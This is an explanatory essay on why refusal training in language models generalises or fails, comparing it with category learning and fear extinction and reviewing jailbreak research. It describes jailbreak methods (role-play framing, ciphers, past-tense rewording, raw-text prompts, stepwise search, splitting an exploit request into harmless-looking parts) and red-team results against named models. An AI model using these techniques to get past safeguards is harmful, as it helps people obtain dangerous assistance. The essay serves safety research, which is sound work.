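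Removing the stock refusal sentence didn't make jailbreaks more effective. Averaged over four sets of jailbreaks and other harmful prompts, Llama gave harmful answers 20% of the time after training on explanations alone and 21% after training on explanations with the stock refusal sentence.

### Harmless prompts with the same cues

Memory researchers call it cue overload when a person ties one cue to so many items that the cue no longer identifies any of them. Returning to a café may help someone remember the one name they learned there, but it helps much less if they learned 200.

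Safety training also ties one cue to many items, but the effect differs because all the harmful items call for the same response. If role-play framing appears only in harmful examples, it predicts refusal perfectly, and the framing itself comes to trigger refusal. Adding harmless role-play requests overloads the cue, which is a problem for students but useful to developers. When role-play appears equally often with refusals and ordinary answers, it no longer indicates which response is right, so the model has to use the content.

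The earlier example with two weights shows why adding harmless requests in the trained forms can work better than adding harmful requests in more forms. Such a harmless request should produce no refusal, so training pushes b to zero, and a must then rise to 1. Varied harmful prompts only approach that result as k grows. A harmless prompt that contains none of the trained forms changes nothing, because the model already doesn't tend to refuse it. So harmless examples should help only if they share the cues that the model wrongly relies on.

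*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the WildJailbreak collection, which applies this idea to jailbreak framings. To create the jailbreaks, a language model rewrites a plain harmful request using several tactics at once. The collection also includes harmless prompts in a similar style. To separate the two accounts, a researcher could add harmless prompts in one framing, such as role-play, to the training data and measure over-refusal in the others. The cue account predicts that over-refusal will fall mainly for role-play, while the invariance account predicts that it will fall for the other framings too.

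*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested harmless prompts that matched the wording and topics of harmful requests rather than their jailbreak framings. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else. For instance, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally.

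They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed, using harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. The model refused 4% of the harmless versions before this fine-tuning and 71% after it. Rewording the harmless versions made almost no difference (71%), but leaving out one detail lowered the rate to 64%, and leaving out several lowered it to 45%.

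The cue account predicts this gradual decline. The small effect of rewording also shows that the cues included more than particular words. The model seems to have linked refusal to the people, objects and actions in the harmful requests, including those unrelated to the harm.

Xue and colleagues next replaced the harmless part of the training set, about 22,000 ordinary instructions, with 248 of these matched prompts. The table shows how often the Llama model refused three kinds of harmless prompt and how often it answered harmful ones.

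| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary instructions | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Difficult OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched prompts greatly reduced over-refusal even though there were far fewer of them, but it stayed well above its original level. A version of Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. The comparison may exaggerate the matched prompts' advantage. A 96% refusal rate on mathematics problems is surprising after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions, especially since ordinary conversations reduced over-refusal in the past-tense study. Something particular to this set-up may have made the ordinary instructions ineffective. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by looking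 for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss refusals worded differently and include harmful answers that begin with an apology.

A closer comparison supports their explanation. Replacing the matched prompts with versions that left out one or more details raised refusals of everyday requests from 21% to between 55% and 60%. The harmless examples therefore had to resemble the harmful ones closely to have much effect.

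That resemblance also led the model to answer more harmful requests, 8% with the close matches compared with 3% to 4% with the less similar versions. The increase was larger with reinforcement learning, where using matched prompts instead of ordinary instructions raised the share of harmful requests answered from 8% to 25%. When the harmful and harmless examples differ by only a few words, the model has to learn a much finer distinction, and it mistakes more harmful requests for harmless ones.

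## Is refusal training closer to learning a category or to unlearning a fear?

Refusal training resembles learning a category because refusals extend to new requests, and it resembles unlearning a fear because the old behaviour can return. Encoding variability theory explains neither feature very well. It explains how people recall items they have already studied, but a model has to refuse requests that were not in its training. A model with safety training can also still produce the harmful answers it has learned to withhold, while a person who forgets a word usually has no competing answer.

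Psychologists have studied these two features separately, in experiments on categories and on fear. Applying their results to safety training is an analogy that only experiments on models could confirm.

### Learning a category from varied examples

In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots into groups. The patterns in each group were distorted versions of a prototype, which people did not see while learning. According to the study's summary, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, people later classified the prototype more easily than other new patterns from the same group. They also classified highly distorted new patterns better when the patterns they had studied were more varied.

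This is closer to handling an unseen jailbreak than recalling a list of words is, because nobody had studied the test patterns and many different patterns called for the same response.

Later research found similar benefits in many other kinds of learning. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, conclude that variety tends to make learning harder at first but eventually improves generalisation. Their review covers more than 150 studies on subjects that include language, movement and face recognition, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in *The role of variability* (2022). Raviv and colleagues distinguish four kinds of variety: the number of different examples, how much the examples differ, the range of situations in which they appear, and the order and timing of practice.

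Experiments on refusals often combine the first two kinds of variety. Kang and colleagues changed only the second, which had a small effect. Kutasov and colleagues changed the situation instead. Results for one kind of variety may therefore not apply to another.

Psychologists disagree about why variety helps people learn categories. Posner and Keele thought that people abstract the prototype from the examples. A related idea is that variety shows learners which features matter. A picture caption on Newswise, a press release service, compares this with training an image-recognition network on rotated, recoloured and partly hidden pictures of a fox, which makes the network learn more slowly but recognise foxes better. The invariance account of varied safety training is a form of the same idea.

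However, people usually classify the exact patterns they studied better than new ones, so they must also remember individual examples. Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, argue that such memories alone may explain why varied practice helps. They had people practise launching a projectile under either constant or varied conditions. They point out that many earlier studies ignored how similar each kind of practice was to the final test. In their account, people store individual attempts, and varied practice leads them to generalise more widely from each one.

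### Similar to what?

A common formula for models that store examples shows how this differs from encoding variability. Applied to refusals, it is

probability of refusal = R / (R + A),

where R is the new prompt's total similarity to the requests that the model learned to refuse, and A is its total similarity to those it learned to answer. Similarity falls with distance d, often as e^(−d).

Suppose that only the nearest example of each kind matters. In an invented case, a reworded harmful request is at distance 1 from a refused example and distance 2 from an answered one, so the formula gives a 0.73 probability of refusal. The same request in cipher is at distances 9 and 10, and the probability is still 0.73, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two distances. In the sampling model, refusal would be very unlikely for a prompt with so little in common with the training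 examples.

Suppose a past-tense version is at distance 1 from a refused request but only 0.5 from an innocent history question. The probability of refusal drops to 0.38. This could explain why putting a request in the past tense so often avoids a refusal, but nobody has measured these distances inside the models that failed.

The formula also accounts for over-refusal. If varied training makes a model generalise more widely from each refused example, R also rises for nearby harmless prompts. Adding similar harmless prompts to the training set raises A and reduces these refusals, as Xue and colleagues found.

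Category learning is a less accurate analogy for the model before safety training, because a language model already has a strong tendency to answer requests. Posner and Keele's participants had no earlier habit of giving those patterns some other label.

### Why an unlearned fear comes back

If a rat repeatedly hears a tone just before a shock, it comes to fear the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the fear fades, which psychologists call extinction. Exposure therapy, which treats phobias by having people safely face what they fear, relies on the same process.

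*Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating* (Hammerman, Penna and colleagues, 2026) describes extinction as creating a memory of safety that competes with the original memory of fear. Extinction does not erase the fear, which can return with time, after new shocks, or in a different place. Psychologists call the last of these renewal.

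*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* defines a context as the background stimuli that stay constant through a session, such as the shape, smell, lighting and floor of a rat's chamber. Renewal, the return of extinguished fear, can occur when the animal goes back to the context where it learned the fear or enters an entirely new one. Fear therefore carries over to new contexts more readily than safety does.

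### Extinction in several places

If safety is tied to the place where it was learned, extinguishing a fear in several places should help the safety carry over to new ones. Gunther, Denniston and Miller (1998) tested this in *Conducting exposure treatment in multiple contexts can prevent relapse*. They taught rats to fear a signal in one place, then extinguished the fear in either one or three other places. When they tested the rats somewhere new, those that had extinction in three places showed less fear than those that had it in one.

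*Extinction in multiple contexts does not necessarily make extinction less vulnerable* (Bouton, García Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2006) found no such benefit in three experiments with rats. Two experiments tested the rats in a new place, and one tested them in the place where they had learned the fear. All the rats had the same number and timing of extinction trials. Each change of place brought back some fear during extinction, but rats with extinction in three places showed just as much renewal at the end as the other rats. Rats that were more afraid during extinction were not less afraid later. This is evidence that the Bjorks' idea that harder practice produces stronger learning does not apply to extinction.

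*Conducting extinction in multiple contexts does not necessarily attenuate the renewal* (Neumann, Lipp and Cory, 2007) also found no benefit, this time in people. Participants learned to expect a shock after a signal. Even after extinction in three or five different contexts, they expected the shock again when they returned to the original context.

Hammerman and colleagues' experiments suggest that the place of the final test matters. Their mice heard three tones a day for two days, each followed by a shock. In three daily extinction sessions, the mice then heard 12 tones without shocks, either in the same place each day or in a different one. From the first session to the third, freezing, the measure of fear, fell by 1.9 and 2.2 standard deviations in two strains of mice when the place changed, compared with 1.1 in both strains when it stayed the same. Changing places also helped when the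 mice already knew the places, so the benefit did not depend on novelty.

The researchers then tested one of the strains in several ways.

| Final test | Less fear after extinction in several places? |
|---|---|
| Two new places, two days later | Yes |
| The same two places, 30 days later | No |
| A new place after 30 days, with an earlier test in a familiar extinction place | Yes |
| The place where the mice learned the fear, at 2 or 30 days | No |
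| An extinction place, after three new shocks | No |

The advantage in new places may have disappeared after 30 days because the first test gave every mouse some extra extinction in those places. But some fear also returned over the month in the mice that had changed places.

The amount of extinction matters too. Laborda and Miller (2013), in *Preventing Return of Fear in an Animal Model of Anxiety*, gave rats a very large number of extinction trials, extinction in several places, or both. Each treatment reduced the return of fear after a delay and a change of place, and the combination worked better than either alone.

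None of this fully explains the conflicting results, since Bouton and colleagues found no benefit even in new places.

The benefit may also depend on brain mechanisms that language models lack. It disappeared when Hammerman and colleagues silenced the upper part of the hippocampus, a region that helps animals recognise places, during the second session. The same treatment had no effect on extinction in a single place. In *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories*, Werne, Chadwick and Seriès (2026) found a similar benefit in a simulated neural network, where extinction spread over four places left less fear in a new place than the same amount of extinction in one. But they designed that network to imitate the brain regions involved in fear, and it has little in common with a language model.

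### When the fear was varied too

Variety can also strengthen the behaviour that extinction is supposed to suppress. In their second experiment, Gunther and colleagues taught rats a fear in either one or three places and then extinguished it in three others. When tested in a new place, the rats that had learned the fear in three places showed more fear than those that had learned it in one.

Chao and McConnell (2024), in *Increased Generalization, Stronger Acquisition, or Reduced Extinction*, looked for the reason in an experiment with 180 people. Participants opened a metal biscuit tin, and a remote-controlled fake cockroach began to crawl inside it. Some met the cockroach in one decorated room and others in three, but everyone opened the tin the same number of times. Two thirds of the participants then opened the tin without the cockroach in a room that looked like a doctor's surgery. In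 a new room, people who had met the cockroach in three rooms expected it more strongly than those who had met it in one.

Chao and McConnell found no sign that learning in three rooms had strengthened the original association or weakened the extinction. They concluded that the expectation had simply generalised more widely. Encoding variability predicts this, except that here variety helped the first lesson to the detriment of the second.

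The result matters for language models because they learn to continue text on a huge range of subjects and in many styles before safety training begins. If the comparison holds, answering has had far more varied training than refusing. A developer who adds five or ten jailbreak types to safety training would still fall far short of that variety.

### How well the comparisons fit refusals

| | Learning a category | Extinguishing a fear | Training refusals |
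|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner learns | Which group a new example belongs to | That a feared signal is now safe | To decline harmful requests |
| What stays stored | Individual examples, a prototype, or both | The original fear | The ability to give harmful answers |
| What counts as new | An example unlike those studied | The same signal in another place | A new request, a new surface form, or both |
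| What variety predicts | Better responses to distant examples, perhaps with a wider category | Less fear in new places, but perhaps not in the original one | More refusals of new jailbreaks, perhaps with more over-refusal |

Extinction is a better guide than encoding variability to what happens when refusals fail. In the sampling model, a learner without the right cues fails to recall the item. A jailbroken model instead returns to its earlier behavior of answering, much as an extinguished fear can return.

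Extinction research also suggests why varied safety training might not survive later training. Hammerman and colleagues extinguished a fear in mice in several places, but new shocks still revived it. The agentic fine-tuning that weakened refusals in Hahm and colleagues' study may have a similar effect to the new shocks. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, teaching facts in varied ways did not protect those facts from later training either. But nobody has compared how well varied and constant safety training hold up against the same later fine-tuning.

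The comparison with fear works less well when a jailbreak changes the request itself. In renewal experiments, the tone stays the same and only the surroundings change. Role-play prompts such as DAN are similar, because they can leave the harmful request intact. A request disguised as computer code is more like a heavily distorted dot pattern, so category learning is the better comparison.

Extinction also has no good counterpart to over-refusal. A therapist wants a fear of spiders to disappear everywhere, but a developer wants the model to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. The model must therefore learn to tell the two apart, which is a category problem. An extinguished fear can also return just because time has passed, and nothing equivalent happens in a finished model.

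Extinguished fear often returns in the place where it was learned, and testing for a similar effect in language models, called renewal, could help to distinguish extinction from encoding variability. For a language model, the closest equivalent of that place is raw text, without the markers that normally separate the user's messages from the model's. Kim, Park and Choi's unfinished requests succeeded far more often against Llama as raw text than in its usual chat format. Renewal could explain the difference, but so could encoding specificity, because raw text lacks the cues that were present when the model learned to refuse.

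A researcher could therefore run safety training in one chat format or several, then test the model on raw text and on an invented format that appears nowhere in its training. Encoding variability predicts that varied training will help to the extent that the test format shares features with the training formats. If extinction is the better analogy, and Hammerman and colleagues' results carry over, variety should help with the invented format but do little for raw text, even when the two share equally little with the training formats.

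## What changes when an attacker chooses the prompt?

Varied training can't guarantee a low failure rate once an attacker chooses the prompt, because the attacker looks for whatever the training missed. It can still make those gaps harder to find. In a memory experiment, by contrast, the researcher picks the test context without knowing what each person has stored, and so can't target the gaps in their memory.

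### Random and chosen prompts in the sampling model

In the sampling model, five varied exposures cover about 67% of the pool. A random prompt with three elements misses everything in store, and so avoids a refusal, about 3.5% of the time. If someone makes 20 independent random attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.035)^20 ≈ 0.51.

An attacker who can find the uncovered third of the pool doesn't need 20 attempts, because a prompt that contains only uncovered elements succeeds every time.

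One result assumes independent attempts, but real attempts are not fully independent, since some requests in the past-tense experiment failed in all 20 rewordings. The other result, guaranteed success, requires that the attacker controls every element of the prompt, that the meaning of the request is not a cue for refusal, and that the model can still understand the request. The developer must also leave the model unchanged in the meantime.

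Most real attackers have partial information about which elements are linked to refusal. If an attacker can tell from each reply whether the element just changed is linked to refusal, they can replace the three elements one at a time and keep each replacement that works. With coverage c, this stepwise search takes 3/(1 − c) attempts on average, while random guessing takes 1/(1 − c)^3.

| Attacker | Constant training (20% covered) | Five varied forms (67% covered) | Ten varied forms (89% covered) |
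|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 2 attempts | 28 attempts | about 800 attempts |
| Searches stepwise | 4 attempts | 9 attempts | 28 attempts |
| Knows the gaps | 1 attempt | 1 attempt | 1 attempt |

Each additional form in training nearly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs when guessing at random, but it increases the number needed for a stepwise search by only a quarter. The benefit of variety therefore depends heavily on how much the attacker learns from failed attempts.

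Each attempt also takes a real attacker time, costs money and risks the loss of access. OpenAI may suspend or ban accounts that show signs of malicious use, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests. Eight hundred attempts might be impractical through an OpenAI account but easy on a model the attacker runs privately.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

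A fixed test gives every model the same prompts. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has one that applies publicly known jailbreaks and measures how much worse a system behaves under attack. These prompts aren't random, but nobody chose them to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. Developers can also train against well-known prompts, so a model's score may improve even if a slightly different attack still works.

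Defences usually do much worse against adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks broke 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found almost no successful attacks. The original models in Han and colleagues' study showed a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

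*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared random prompts with chosen ones. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings, encodings and fake earlier conversations, mostly from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and experts assembled another 500. The researchers counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They also estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

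| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 from experts | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

For the two weaker models, choosing the combinations raised the success rate 12-fold and 26-fold. A determined attacker could probably do better, because the experts did not tailor their jailbreaks to any model, and Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Random testing was still a good guide to where the weaknesses were, since random jailbreaks worked best in almost the same fields as the experts' jailbreaks (a rank correlation of 0.93).

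Finding no working combination in 1,000 random draws is still compatible with a true success rate of about 3 in 1,000. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands could work even though a sample of this size found none. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation's own summary of the results, cautions that the dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's tools, and that a model without a known universal jailbreak is not certified as secure.

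### How robust are the leading models?

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol depend heavily on who picks the prompts. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it in July 2026. But according to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those particular jailbreaks before release, which may partly explain why Timm and colleagues later found none. The institute expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

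The same thing happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, but the institute's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

GPT-5.6 Sol looks far weaker on OpenAI's own fixed test. OpenAI had attacking models write prompts to get past GPT models, then tested each model without the filters and monitors that protect the released product. The table shows the share of these prompts each model refused.

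| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 6% | 97% |
| Biology, severe risk | 10% | 98% |
| Violence, moderate | 22% | 95% |
| Violence, severe | 48% | 98% |
| Cyberattacks | 59% | 92% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are expected because the attackers aimed the prompts at earlier models. In the sampling model, the prompts come from the older models' gaps, and GPT-6 Astra's gaps may be elsewhere.

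The scores are still good evidence that refusals generalised to some extent. Half of the prompts in each set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Even if Astra refused every prompt in the other half, it must have refused at least 83% of this model's cyber prompts to reach its overall score, and at least 89% of its prompts in the other four categories.

OpenAI also ran an adaptive test, in which attackers responded to the model's answers over several turns. To pass at n attempts, a model had to avoid giving unsafe help in every one. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from those in its training. This is stronger evidence than the fixed test, but OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of varied attacks from the effects of other changes in training.

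Astra's protection is incomplete. OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together, and found more that got the model to help develop software exploits. It then added defences against them. One part of this testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. The testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers can't do. Four outside organisations found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

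Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an automated attacker that works much like the stepwise search. It can make up to 400 calls to the model, receives feedback when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5.

Human testers from Trajectory Labs also spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and obtained no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, they divided an attack into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows, each of which looked defensive or educational. In four of those sessions, they obtained a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

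Training on more surface forms can't stop this approach, because no single request is harmful. A model that refused all such requests would also refuse much ordinary security work. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable's help, so the approach may give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The tests covered Fable 5.1's safety classifiers as well as its refusals, so the results don't show how much of the protection came from training the model.

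### Can variety raise the cost of an attack?

A defence can be useful even if a determined attacker eventually gets past it. The UK AI Security Institute's red-teamers (testers who act as attackers) used to take minutes to find a universal jailbreak and later took several hours, roughly 40 times as long, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

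This is a real increase in the effort an attack takes, but varied training may have contributed little to it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Xander Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort. He also reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. This gap suggests that developers had concentrated on particular dangers, and that most of the protection did not come from a general ability to recognise disguised requests.

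Developers can also respond to each new jailbreak. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks that the institute had found to measure and improve its monitoring systems. In the sampling model, training on a newly discovered jailbreak covers the elements it contains, so the attacker must look elsewhere. If a large gap remains, finding the next jailbreak will take about as much effort as finding the last. If the training generalizes beyond those elements, each new jailbreak should take more effort than the one before. Measuring the time to the next jailbreak after every repair would help show which is happening.

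An attack success rate alone can hide such differences. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that complies immediately with one that resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. The attack success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both, but the second model takes ten times as much effort to break. The researchers call this effort the work factor, a term from computer security. They measure it in computing operations, including those of any model that helps write the attacks.

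The table compares Alibaba's Qwen3 4B with a version that had extra safety training through reinforcement learning. It shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded within ten steps, and how much computing each needed to succeed on half of the harmful requests.

| Attack | Success, original / safety-trained | Trillions of operations, original / safety-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the prompt (PAIR) | 98% / 75% | 31.3 / 44.8 |
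| Ready-made jailbreak templates | 86% / 83% | 21.2 / 24.5 |
| Automatically generated strings | 36% / 67% | never reached half / 189.0 |

An attacker can choose the cheapest method. Templates were the cheapest both before and after training, and their cost rose by only about 16%. A test using only PAIR would therefore have made the training seem more protective than it was. Automatically generated strings became more effective after training but remained much more expensive than the alternatives. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not vary the training prompts, so their experiment shows how to measure the cost of an attack, but not how varied prompts affect it.

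To find out whether variety makes a model harder to jailbreak, researchers would need to attack two copies of the model, one with constant and one with varied safety training. They would develop a new adaptive attack against each copy, give every attacker the same limit on effort, and plot the share of successful requests against the effort used. If variety helps, attackers will need more effort to reach any given success rate on the varied copy, even with the most efficient method. If the varied copy does better on a fixed test but adaptive attacks break it with no more effort than the constant copy, training has only covered the prompts in the test.

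The attackers' budget must be large enough to break at least the constant copy. Otherwise, the test gives only a lower bound on the budget needed to break each copy. The researchers also have to agree beforehand on what counts as success. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker announced a jailbreak, but the company said it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. As in any fair test of variety, both copies also need to answer harmless requests about equally often.

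A jailbreak can also cost much more to find than to use. If one person spends $10,000 finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, a thousand others can use it for almost nothing until the developer responds. Varied training would give more protection if it also made jailbreaks less reusable, so that a prompt that worked for one harmful request failed for the next. A test could measure this by trying each successful prompt, unchanged, on harmful requests that the attacker had not worked on.
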